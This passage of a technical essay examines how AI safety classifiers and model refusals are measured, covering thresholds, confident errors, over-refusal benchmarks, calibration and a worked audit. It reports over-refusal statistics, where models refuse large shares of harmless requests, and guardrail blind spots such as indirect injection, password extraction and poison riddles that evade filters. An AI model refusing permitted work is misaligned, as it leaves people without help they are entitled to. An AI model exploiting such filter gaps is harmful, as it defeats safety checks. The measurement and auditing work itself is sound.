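Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues had already found the same effect in research at Apple, described in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025). They trained Llama-3-8B to classify text as safe or unsafe and averaged the results over nine test datasets. With written reasoning and the default threshold of 0.5, the model detected 76.9% of unsafe items and had a false-positive rate of 15.3%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, detection fell to 13.8%, compared with 40.0% without written reasoning.

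If all the flagged items had been tied, flagging a random fifteenth of them would have detected about 5%, so some of the order survived at the top of the scale. But on two of the nine test sets, detection at 1% was zero, even though the default threshold had detected 97.4% of unsafe items on one of them.

Chegini and colleagues traced the bunching to the model's reasoning. They stopped the model after each word or part of a word and read its score. In one example, the model's estimated probability that a harmless input was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. The reasoning had produced a mistake, and the final score looked the same as one for a real threat.

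Written reasoning improved accuracy overall, so a team that compares guardrails by accuracy would choose the version with reasoning and discover the bunching only when somebody asks for fewer false alarms. Combining the scores from both versions kept much of each one's strengths, but this also changes the scores, not just the threshold.

### Confident errors

Some systems withhold a language model's answer if its confidence is too low, much as Gogulapati's system skipped uncertain images. These systems still let through wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence.

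Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured how often that happens with factual questions. They defined the model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.96 has a confidence of 0.97. They defined a confident error as a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95.

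The study tested five pairs of open models on 22,267 questions. One model in each pair had been trained only to predict text, and the other had also been post-trained to follow instructions. The models without post-training each made between 38 and 104 confident errors, while the post-trained models each made between 560 and 2,061, at least ten times as many in every pair.

Raising the threshold above 0.95 helped somewhat. Of Mistral-7B's confident answers, 74.6% were right. When the system withheld the least confident fifth of them, 77.7% of the rest were right. By that count, the higher threshold removed about 30% of the confident errors and 17% of the correct answers. Asking again was no better, because 68% of the errors stayed the same when Huang and colleagues sampled new answers with some randomness.

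They also tried withholding answers based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. This test used equal numbers of confident errors and confident correct answers. They first used fixed thresholds, then thresholds tuned to keep at least 97% of the correct answers.

| Model | Errors removed, fixed thresholds | Correct answers kept, fixed thresholds | Errors removed, tuned thresholds | Correct answers kept, tuned thresholds |
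|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28% | 89% | 8% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 42% | 84% | 8% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 67% | 7% | 99% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 65% | 54% | 5% | 99% |

Other adjustments that need no retraining, such as telling the model to admit uncertainty or to check its own answer, also either left most confident errors in place or lost too many correct answers. The worst case was Tulu 3, which withdrew nearly all its answers when asked to check them and kept 2% of the correct ones.

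Huang and colleagues conclude that adjustments at this stage can't solve the problem, but that conclusion depends partly on their 97% rule. Out of 1,000 confident answers from Mistral, about 254 are wrong. The fixed thresholds would remove about 107 of those, along with about 123 correct answers. By Elkan's cost rule, this is worth doing if a confident error is at least slightly worse than a withheld correct answer, which may not be true for a quiz app but surely is for a medical reference tool. The thresholds still don't make the model any better at distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones, and more than half of the confident errors remain.

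They had more success when they changed the training itself, limiting how strongly post-training could push the model towards one answer over another. After eight passes through the training data, the model made 35% fewer confident errors than one trained with the standard method. After a single pass, the difference was only 2.4%, so the benefit came mostly from preventing damage that long training would have caused.

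The evidence comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than today's commercial systems, and from questions with short factual answers. It doesn't measure how confidently a safety filter misses harmful requests. The published figures are also inconsistent. One table gives Qwen3-8B 1,768 confident errors after post-training, and another gives it 924. Post-training lowers Mistral's accuracy in the first table but raises it in the second. Confident errors increase in both tables, so the evidence that they increase is stronger than the evidence for how much.

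### What a new threshold leaves visible

These faults differ in what happens after a developer changes the threshold, and in which figure would still give them away.

| Fault | What a new threshold does | Figure that can still show the fault |
|---|---|---|
| All scores shift together | Repairs it, if set for the shifted traffic | None, because both error rates recover |
| Attacks packed just below the threshold | Repairs it, if the extra false positives are affordable | Detection for that kind of attack at the chosen budget |
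| Scores bunched at the extremes | Offers few settings between flagging too much and too little | Detection at a strict false-positive rate |
| Harmful requests rank below harmless ones | Exchanges one error for the other | Both error rates together |
| One category missed | Can cover it by catching more of the other categories | Detection for that category |
| Confident errors | Removes some, along with correct answers | Errors that remain and correct answers lost |

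How well MTK appears to work on Llama-2 depends on which figures its developer reports. With the Dolly threshold, she could report 97% detection and a false-positive rate of about 5% on Dolly, but the false-positive rate on real users' prompts is 24%. Resetting the threshold could lower that rate to about 5%, but average detection would then be 57%. Readers would see the 11% detection rate for the SAA family only if she listed the families separately.

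## Whether a model that refuses more is better at recognising harm

Unlike a detector, a language model that decides for itself whether to refuse usually gives no score, only an answer or a refusal. When a new version refuses more harmful requests, a tester therefore has no scores to show whether the model recognises harm better or is just more willing to refuse.

### A refusal threshold inside the model

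Developers usually change how often a model refuses by changing the mix of refusals and answers in its training data, which means retraining it each time. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) built a way to adjust the refusal rate without repeated retraining. In the training data for Llama-3-8B, they put one special token before every refusal and a different one before every ordinary answer. The trained model therefore begins each reply with one of the two tokens, and the rest of the reply usually matches it.

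The model's probability for the refusal token works as a score. The operator chooses a threshold T, and the system inserts the refusal token whenever its probability is above T. If the token has a probability of 0.3 for some request, the model will refuse at T = 0.1 and answer at T = 0.5. Replies did not always match the token they began with. Of 1,048 replies that began with the refusal token, 29 were answers, and of 323 that began with the other token, 46 were refusals.

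Jain and colleagues tested the model on five kinds of request it should refuse, 1,000 in total, and on 379 similar requests it should answer. Only one of the five kinds was about safety. The others included incomplete questions and tasks the model can't do. With T at 0.1, the average refusal rate across the five kinds rose from 91% to about 94%, but the model also refused 22.8% of the requests it should have answered, up from 13.3%.

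Giving each kind of refusal its own token worked better. Lowering the threshold for the two kinds the model missed most often raised refusals of those kinds by five and eight percentage points, while wrong refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

### Separating ability from readiness

Most models have no such token, so a tester sees only how often they refuse. Signal detection theory can still separate ability from readiness. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, the theory models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

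d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64. The sensitivity, d′, uses the observed rates to estimate the distance d between the two bell curves in the earlier examples. The criterion, c, gives the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily.

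| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Second | 98% | 20% | 2.90 | −0.61 |

The second model is no better than the first at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, although it looks safer because it misses 2% of harmful requests instead of 10%. With a lower threshold, the first model could miss harmful requests and refuse harmless ones at nearly the same rates as the second.

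These formulas assume that both bell curves have the same spread. If they don't, moving the threshold changes d′ even if the model itself hasn't changed. Suppose harmless requests have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful ones have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless requests gives a d′ of 2.55, and one that flags 20% gives 2.28. A small difference in d′ is therefore weak evidence of a difference in ability.

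With that caution, we can apply the formulas to the refusal-token experiment, again averaging over the five kinds of refusal. Lowering the threshold changed c from −0.11 to −0.42 but only reduced d′ from 2.44 to 2.34. Adding about 1,000 training examples of borderline requests with proper answers had raised d′ from 1.88 to 2.44, mostly by cutting wrong refusals from 32.9% to 13.3%.

Changing a model's written instructions is more like moving a threshold than like training the model. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models 72 system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Every model refused more readily when the instructions stressed refusing than when they stressed answering. More detailed instructions lowered the average c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and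 2.41. A developer who rewrites the system prompt until the refusal figures look right is therefore mostly tuning a threshold, even if there is no number to adjust.

Gupta and Tanwisuth warn that d′ calculated from refusals does not directly measure whether a model recognises harm. They counted only explicit refusals, so a model that answered a dangerous request with harmless advice was scored as having missed the harm. Such answers are common. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared labels on prompts with labels on whole exchanges and found that most disagreements were malicious prompts that had received safe responses.

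### The correlation in OR-Bench

The best-known evidence that models become safer by over-refusing comes from Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*. They had an open model, Mixtral 8x7B, write harmful requests and turn each one into five that sound harmful but are not. Three other models then voted on which rewrites were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models of the time had refused, and another 600 that are harmful.

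Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). Cui and colleagues concluded that most models accept more over-refusal in exchange for more safety.

The correlation shows that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. It can't show that they were equally good at telling the two apart, because a rank correlation uses only the order of the models. Suppose three models refuse 90%, 95% and 99% of harmful requests, and 5%, 6% and 7% of harmless ones. The correlation is 1, but d′ rises from 2.9 to 3.8.

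Calculating d′ from the published refusal rates gives a more varied picture:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Hard harmless prompts refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 94.7% | 57.4% | 1.43 | −0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 62.1% | 12.7% | 1.45 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 96.5% | 12.7% | 2.95 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.7% | 94.4% | 1.16 | −2.17 |
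| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.0% | 43.8% | 2.04 | −0.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.7% | 37.7% | 1.11 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.0% | 3.0% | 2.41 | 0.68 |

The two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo fit the idea of a trade-off almost exactly, because the later one behaves like the earlier one with a higher threshold. GPT-4 Turbo doesn't fit it, because it refused the same share of harmless prompts as the later GPT-3.5 Turbo but far more of the harmful ones. GPT-4 Turbo was one of the three models that voted on which prompts were harmless, which probably helped it. Llama-3.1-70B would look worse than its predecessor in a test that used only harmful prompts, although its d′ is more than twice as high.

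The values of d′ also depend heavily on the test. Claude 2.1 refused every harmful prompt, and because z(100%) is infinite, its d′ can't be calculated without a correction. The usual correction, which *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) also uses, adds half a refusal to the count and one to the number of requests. With it, Claude 2.1's d′ is about 0.3 on the hard set, where it refused 99.8% of harmless prompts, and about 2.5 on the full set of 80,000, where it refused 73%. The hard set consists of prompts that leading models had refused, so it makes those models look especially poor. Values of d′ are only comparable between models tested on the same prompts.

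### Whether newer models improved both rates

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten open models on the same 850 requests. Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B had a d′ of 1.82, Qwen-2.5-72B had 2.35 and the more recent Qwen-3.6-35B had 2.94. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, because Qwen-3.6-35B has about half as many parameters as Qwen-2.5-72B. Gupta and Tanwisuth also report 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5, but these scores are too uncertain to rank the three models. They tested each on only 28 to 30 requests, and a person who checked 105 of the three models' replies agreed with the automatic labels on 69% of them.

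The correlation in OR-Bench has not held everywhere. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a care robot and found no overall correlation between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones. The models that carried out the fewest harmful instructions, among them Claude, GPT-5 and the better Gemini models, mostly refused no more harmless instructions than much less safe models did. Exceptions included Claude Opus 4.6, which refused 33.5% of harmless instructions. Within families whose models all carried out few harmful instructions, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more. This would make sense if families differ in their ability to recognise harm, while versions within a family differ mainly in how readily they refuse.

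Other tests show that models still have room to improve at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which covers national security and public safety in Korean and American settings, no model kept both its harmful compliance score below 15% and its over-refusal score below 2%. *Health-ORSC-Bench* tested 30 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, on harmless health questions close to the boundary with harmful ones, and safety-optimised models often refused up to 80% of the hardest questions.

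Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six commercial models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, and logged blocks by external classifiers, like those on Fable 5's biology questions, separately from the models' own refusals. The classic over-refusal tests were close to saturated, so they can barely distinguish such models. A low refusal rate on harmless prompts also does not show how a model handles harmful ones.

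### Training methods that reduce over-refusal

Comparing a single model before and after a change in training gives clearer evidence than comparing different companies' products. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) first looked at why refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together. When a model learns to refuse one prompt, its chance of refusing another rises roughly in proportion to how similarly the two prompts affect its weights. They found that harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", affected the weights in very similar ways, and that ordinary safety training did not reduce this similarity.

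They therefore added a stage before safety training, in which they used 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless lookalikes to train the model to push its internal representations of the two groups apart. Safety training then went ahead as usual. The table compares models with and without the extra stage. The values in the last column are rough because they count every safe response to a harmful prompt as a refusal.

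| Model | Safe responses to harmful prompts | OR-Bench harmless prompts refused | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 81% | 28% → 17% | 1.2 → 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% → 94% | 66% → 29% | 1.2 → 2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 93% → 91% | 41% → 15% | 1.7 → 2.4 |

Only the smallest model improved on both rates. The other two models' safety scores fell by a point or two, but they refused far fewer harmless prompts, a much better trade-off than changing a threshold would have achieved. For Qwen2.5-7B, adding the lookalikes to the ordinary safety training had reduced refusals only to 47%. However, after the extra stage, a judge model rated Qwen2.5-7B's answers better than before only 45.8% of the time, and accuracy fell slightly on several knowledge tests.

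*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that gave the best or joint-best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on harmless prompts. The method also raised the score of Google's Gemma-7B on one safety test from 0.90 to 0.97. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a method that rewards a small reasoning model for exploring a harmful line of thought and then returning to a safe answer. It reports less over-refusal on ambiguous prompts without a loss of safety.

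Changing only the labels in the training data can help a little. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a different labelling method lowered refusals of harmless prompts from 45.6% to 40.5%, while refusals of toxic prompts stayed at about 85%. But more replies to harmless prompts also hit the length limit, so fewer refusals did not necessarily mean more complete answers.

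### Disputed labels

All of these results depend on someone's judgement of which requests are harmless, and people often disagree about that. *ORFuzz* (2025) asked users about prompts that two benchmarks label harmless. The share of users who called a prompt toxic ranged from 0% to 60% on XSTest, a set of 250 hand-written prompts, and from 5% to 97.5% on OR-Bench. Refusing a prompt that nearly everyone considers toxic is arguably not a mistake.

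Cui and colleagues estimated that if 10% of their prompts had been harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those kept would be harmful. Selecting the prompts that models refuse can raise this share. If models refuse 95% of these mislabelled prompts and 10% of the truly harmless ones, mislabelled prompts make up about 15% of those refused.

Such errors affect some models more than others. Suppose 10% of the "harmless" requests in the earlier example were really harmful. The first model would then appear to refuse 13.5% of harmless requests and the second 27.8%. Their measured d′ would be 2.38 and 2.64, although their real ability is about the same. The bad labels would make the model that refuses more readily look better at recognising harm.

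Keeping only the prompts that everyone considers harmless may make the test too easy. In the *ORFuzz* experiments, three of five models refused none of XSTest's harmless prompts.

People disagree more about whether an answer is harmful than about whether it is a refusal. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), two annotators agreed on whether a reply was a refusal for 97.9% of replies to XSTest. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, one annotator marked 161 exchanges as harmful and another marked 103.

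Disputed labels are unlikely to explain the largest training gains. The share of OR-Bench prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose by 37 percentage points after the extra training stage. If mislabelling explained the whole rise, more than a third of the prompts would have to be harmful ones that the model had newly begun to answer, yet its rate of safe responses on separate tests of harmful prompts fell by only one point. Its refusal rate also fell from 13% to 4% on CoCoNot and from 13% to 6% on OKTest, two sets of harmless prompts that people had checked.

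## Measurements that reveal a hidden fault

A classifier's scores allow more detailed tests than a count of refusals. Anyone with the scores and the correct labels can look for faults that the summary figures hide.

### Sweeping the threshold

The simplest test is to try every threshold, count the harmful and harmless requests flagged at each one, and report the detection rate at a few strict false-positive rates, such as 5%, 1% and 0.1%. This test shows whether scores are bunched at the extremes and whether attacks are clustered just below the threshold, both of which can occur even when the AUROC is high.

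A classifier that does better than another at one false-positive rate may do worse at a stricter one. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared a probe that reads Llama-3.1-8B with two of Meta's guardrails, each time setting the probe's threshold to match the guardrail's false-positive rate. In the table, indirect injection means hiding instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as an email.

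| Attack | Probe, 0.4% false positives | Prompt Guard 2, 0.4% | Probe, 3% false positives | Llama Guard, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 46% | 37% | 64% | 97% |
| Jailbreaks | 20% | 49% | 56% | 29% |
| Indirect injection | 21% | 37% | 60% | 27% |
| Extracting a password | 12% | 100% | 54% | 15% |

At 3%, the probe caught more than twice as many hidden instructions as Llama Guard. At 0.4%, it caught far fewer than Prompt Guard 2, and it missed nearly nine in ten attempts to extract a password. A company that saw only the results at 3% would have had little warning of these failures.

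The tester has to count the flagged requests at each threshold, not estimate them from a curve. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked published error rates for guardrails that judge AI agents by comparing texts. The public code had interpolated between points on the curve. For one very simple classifier, interpolation gave a false-positive rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, but counting gave 1.5% (23 out of 1,500). Counting changed the false-positive rate in 19 of the 21 cases.

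Some guardrails give labels instead of scores, which leaves very few settings to try. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guardrails on about 79,000 texts. One of these, Qwen Guard, labels a text safe, controversial or unsafe. Counting "controversial" as unsafe raised its detection rate from 47% to 84% and moved it from tenth place to first. The paper's precision figures imply that the share of safe texts it flagged also rose, from about 7% to 46%. The higher ranking therefore came from choosing which labels to count as unsafe, which is a choice of threshold.

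Testing at a strict false-positive rate also requires many harmless requests. With 1,000 harmless requests, a 0.1% limit allows only one false alarm, so one odd request can determine the threshold. Even with enough data, a threshold sweep that pools all harmful requests can miss a failure in one small category.

### Results by category, language and source

To find a failing category, the tester divides the harmful requests by type of harm, language and source, then counts the detections in each group. The tester needs to do the same for harmless requests, because a filter may block one group's ordinary questions far more often than another's.

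Qwen Guard detected 84% of the 43,393 unsafe texts, but this overall rate hides a large gap between two collections of harmful requests. It caught all 103 prompts from HarmBench but only 84 of the 154 from StrongREJECT. The next four guardrails in the ranking each caught all 154. The 70 misses lowered Qwen Guard's overall rate by less than 0.2 percentage points because StrongREJECT supplied so few of the unsafe texts.

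The 95% confidence interval for 84 out of 154 runs from about 47% to 62%, so chance can't explain the difference from 100%. The perfect result on HarmBench is less certain than it looks, because a guardrail that misses 3% of such prompts would still catch all 103 about one time in 23. Measuring a detection rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 examples in each group.

A low detection rate in one category may also reflect a disagreement about what is harmful. Llama Guard caught 81% of the violent texts in the same study but only 12% of the profane ones. A company that permits swearing might consider the low rate for profanity correct. The tester has to check the guardrail's own policy before calling it a fault.

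The groups can also overlap, which makes the cause hard to identify. Harsh and colleagues took all their safe texts from one collection, so we can't tell from their data how often each guardrail would flag harmless texts from the others. They also tested only English. In Fomin's data, the probe caught 56% of 1,034 jailbreaks in several languages, but these came from a single collection, so we can't tell whether the language or the style of the prompts caused the misses. A cleaner test would use translations of the same harmful and harmless requests, with speakers of each language checking that the meaning was preserved.

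### Holding out whole sources

Ordinary held-out examples come from the same collections as the training data, so a classifier can do well on them by recognising which collection each one came from. If every email in the data is harmless and every role-playing prompt is an attack, the classifier can learn to tell emails from role-play and still get an excellent score.

Fomin tested for this with 18 collections, about 105,000 prompts in all, of which 47% were malicious. The procedure has three steps:

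1. Leave out one collection and train the classifier on all the others.
2. Test it on the collection left out.
3. Repeat until every collection has been the test set once, then combine the results.

Fomin merged two similar collections, which left 17 to hold out. The table compares this test with ordinary cross-validation, in which every collection appears in both the training and the test data.

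| Model the probe reads | AUROC, familiar sources | AUROC, unseen sources |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The familiar-source figures are almost identical, so they would have given no reason to prefer the first two models. Results for individual collections varied even more. The Llama probe caught 91% of one set of direct harmful requests and 43% of another, so a table by category would have shown a misleading 70%. The same probe caught 99% of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

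Part of the fall in AUROC may come from how Fomin combined the results. The combined figure is calculated from the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers. If their scales differ, a harmful prompt scored by one can rank below a harmless prompt scored by another, even when each classifier ranks its own data well. But this can't explain the results within single collections. In those that contained both harmful and harmless prompts, AUROC ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655.

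It is also unclear how much the probe relied on recognising which collection a prompt came from. Eleven of the 17 collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, and a second classifier identified a prompt's collection from the same activations 89% of the time. Yet when Fomin took another version of the probe and removed features that seemed to depend on particular collections, its average AUROC hardly changed. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small collections more weight, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points.

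A classifier can pass this test and still fail in use, because collections written in similar ways share the same gaps and none of them includes an attacker who adapts to the filter. The full procedure requires retraining the classifier once for each source. An outsider who cannot do that has to find a source the developer never used, which is difficult if the developer does not publish the training data.

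### A threshold far from its default

When Fomin pooled the Llama probe's scores on unseen sources, F1 was highest at a threshold of 0.01, where it reached 0.848, compared with 0.793 at the default of 0.5. A threshold this far from the default doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, because 0.01 was also the correct threshold in the earlier example of Elkan's cost rule.

A better check is to compare the threshold with the one that the developer's goal implies. For F1, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a simple rule. F1 can be written as

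F1 = 2 × harmful requests flagged / (all requests flagged + all harmful requests)

Flagging one more request that has probability p of being harmful adds an average of 2p to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. With calibrated scores, the best threshold is therefore half the best F1, so it is never more than 0.5.

For Fomin's probe, half of 0.848 is about 0.42, but the best threshold was actually 0.01. The scores on unseen sources were therefore badly calibrated, and many attacks must have scored close to zero. Adjusting the threshold can repair this defect if those attacks still score above harmless prompts.

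A very low threshold can also mean that the scores contain almost no information. Lipton and colleagues proved that if a classifier gives every request the same score, flagging everything maximises F1. This can mask a fault, as in BIPIA, one of Fomin's collections. About 95% of its prompts are malicious, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of about 0.98. The probe ranked these prompts poorly, with an AUROC of 0.655, but its F1 was 17 percentage points higher at the best threshold of 0.01 than at the default. Lowering the threshold raised F1 without making the probe any better at recognising attacks.

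Best thresholds that differ between sources are a clearer warning. In Fomin's data, they ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so no single setting suited every source. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of an attack detector, measures this variation. It sets one threshold for all sources at a false-positive rate of 1%, finds the threshold that would give the same rate on each source alone, and reports how widely these thresholds vary. This would reveal a source whose harmless requests score unusually high, but not riddles that the filter misses in every source, because it uses only harmless requests.

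A threshold close to 0.5 is not evidence of a good classifier. A filter that handles common attacks well but misses one rare kind entirely may reach its target without any change to the threshold.

### Carrying a threshold to new data

A tester can apply the threshold chosen for one source to another, as Tehabsim and colleagues did from Dolly to ToxicChat, and compare the result with what she intended. This is closer to what users will experience than a test that adjusts the threshold for each source.

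Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) did this in *UNIGUARD* with a small guardrail that decides a case only when it is confident enough, and otherwise passes it to a person or a stronger model. The threshold applied to the guardrail's confidence in its verdict, not to how harmful a text seemed. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 on their development data, among those that let the guardrail decide at least 80% of cases itself. They then applied it to three unfamiliar benchmarks, one made of records of AI agents using tools and two that test whether a model can tell if behaviour breaks a stated policy.

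They tested one version with their calibration method and one without it.

| Benchmark | Cases decided, without calibration | Cases decided, with calibration | F1 on decided cases, without | F1 on decided cases, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34% | 73% | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 42% | 78% | 79.9 | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 41% | 76% | 85.4 | 82.3 |

A company that planned for human reviewers to handle a fifth of cases would have had to send them about three-fifths with the uncalibrated version. It would not have seen this problem in either common measure of accuracy. The two versions had nearly the same F1 on all cases, and the uncalibrated version looked better on the cases each version decided because it had kept only those it was most confident about. A test of which version's confidence ranks cases better would need both to decide the same share.

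The calibration method presents the same case in several forms, such as a single request, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. During training, Pham and colleagues penalised the guardrail when its confidence on one form did not match how well it did on the others, and penalised overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence.

When a threshold fails on new data, the tester has to find out whether the scores have shifted, which a new threshold can fix, or the ranking has become worse. If AUROC is unchanged but the false-positive rate has jumped, the scores have probably shifted. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns systems that detect cars in laser scans, adds a third cause, an increase in wrong detections, which a new threshold can't undo.

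The same check works after a model update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a guardrail as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or halves. But a threshold that works just as well after the update shows only that the new results resemble the old ones. If the filter missed riddles about poisons before, it may still miss the same share.

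### Grouping loss

A classifier can be calibrated overall even though its scores are wrong for every group of requests. Suppose 1,000 requests score 0.30, and 300 of them are harmful, so the score is right on average. Half are plain chemistry questions, of which 5% are harmful, and half are role-playing prompts, of which 55% are harmful. The score is far too high for the chemistry questions and far too low for the role-playing prompts.

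At a threshold of 0.40, the filter lets all 1,000 prompts through, including 275 harmful role-playing prompts, and at 0.30 it blocks them all, including 475 harmless chemistry questions. If 0.40 is the right threshold by the cost rule, the filter should block the role-playing prompts and pass the chemistry questions, but no threshold on this score can do that.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, developed a way to estimate this kind of error, known as grouping loss. Let Q be the true probability that a request is harmful, given everything in it, and let C be the average of Q over all requests with the same score. For squared error,

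grouping loss = average of (Q − C)²

If each group in the example is uniform, Q is 0.05 or 0.55 and C is 0.30, so the grouping loss is 0.25², or 0.0625. The calibration loss, which measures how far the scores are from C, is zero. A classifier's total expected error is the sum of these two losses and an irreducible loss due to chance.

A classifier with grouping loss can make the best possible decisions at its original threshold but stop doing so when someone changes that threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues gave an example in which a score of 0.7 covers two regions with true rates of 0.6 and 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier treats both regions correctly. If a developer later raises the threshold to 0.75, the classifier should flag only the second region, but it can't separate the two because they have the same score.

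The grouping loss can't be calculated directly because nobody knows Q for a single request. Instead, the method divides requests with similar scores into regions, calculates the harmful share in each, and measures how much the shares differ. It corrects for differences that arise by chance in small regions, and for the error of treating similar scores as identical. The result is a lower bound because it misses any variation within a region. If both regions contain the same mixture of chemistry and role-play, the estimate is zero. A high estimate is therefore evidence of a fault, but a low one may only mean the tester chose the wrong regions.

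Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in existing networks for images and text, especially on data unlike the training data.

### Predicting the guardrail's errors

All these tests, except some checks of false positives, need labelled harmful requests. Companies often lack labels for real traffic, and privacy rules may forbid staff from reading it. *CorrectGuard* describes a way to search such traffic for errors. A second model, trained on public labelled data, predicts from a request and the guardrail's verdict whether the verdict is right.

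The Microsoft study used 13 datasets and held out each in turn. It tested three open guardrails, whose verdicts were right 58%, 68% and 69% of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given instructions and ten examples, was best at predicting whether the verdicts of the weakest guardrail, Granite Guardian, were right. It judged 84% of those verdicts correctly and identified 72% of the guardrail's errors. When it called a verdict wrong, it was right about 75% of the time.

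These results depend as much on GPT-5.4 as on the method. The guardrail can only answer "safe" or "unsafe", so predicting that its verdict is wrong is the same as giving the opposite verdict. A model that judges 84% of verdicts correctly could replace the guardrail and be right 84% of the time. The test is still useful if the second model is too slow or expensive to screen all traffic, but it can only find faults that the second model does not share. With Granite Guardian, two versions of the method did not improve results on either a collection of attacks in emails or a collection of ordinary instructions.

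The predictions are also poor estimates of how often the guardrail fails. The calibration gap of about 20 percentage points mentioned earlier comes from smaller models that gave probabilities, because GPT-5.4 gave only yes-or-no answers. Assuming that the same guardrail was always right gave a gap of 31 points. A company should not average these probabilities and publish the result as its guardrail's accuracy.

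The order of the predictions is more reliable. In the best pairing, the guardrail's accuracy was about 37 percentage points higher in the fifth of cases where its verdicts were predicted most likely to be correct than in the fifth where they were predicted least likely. Where the rules allow people to read some requests, reviewers can start with those that received the most doubtful verdicts, which may reveal a kind of attack nobody had thought to test.

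### A worked audit

Suppose a company reports that its filter catches 92% of harmful requests and flags 4% of harmless ones. The company reached these rates by lowering the filter's threshold from 0.50 to 0.20, and measured them on 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests. An auditor receives each request's score, label and source. The threshold alone does not worry her, because 0.20 suits calibrated scores if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

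She sweeps the threshold through stricter settings and finds a detection rate of 81% at a false-positive rate of 1% and 58% at 0.1%. Detection falls gradually, so the scores are not bunched at the extremes.

**Breakdown.** She divides the harmful requests by category and source:

| Category | Source | Harmful requests | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Public collection | 500 | 490 |
| Hacking | Public collection | 400 | 384 |
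| Poisons | Public collection | 40 | 39 |
| Poisons | Riddles by outside experts | 60 | 7 |

The public collections also supplied the training data. The riddles did not, so they are a held-out source. The filter caught 12% of the sixty riddles. That is enough examples to rule out bad luck, because the true catch rate is very unlikely to be above 25%.

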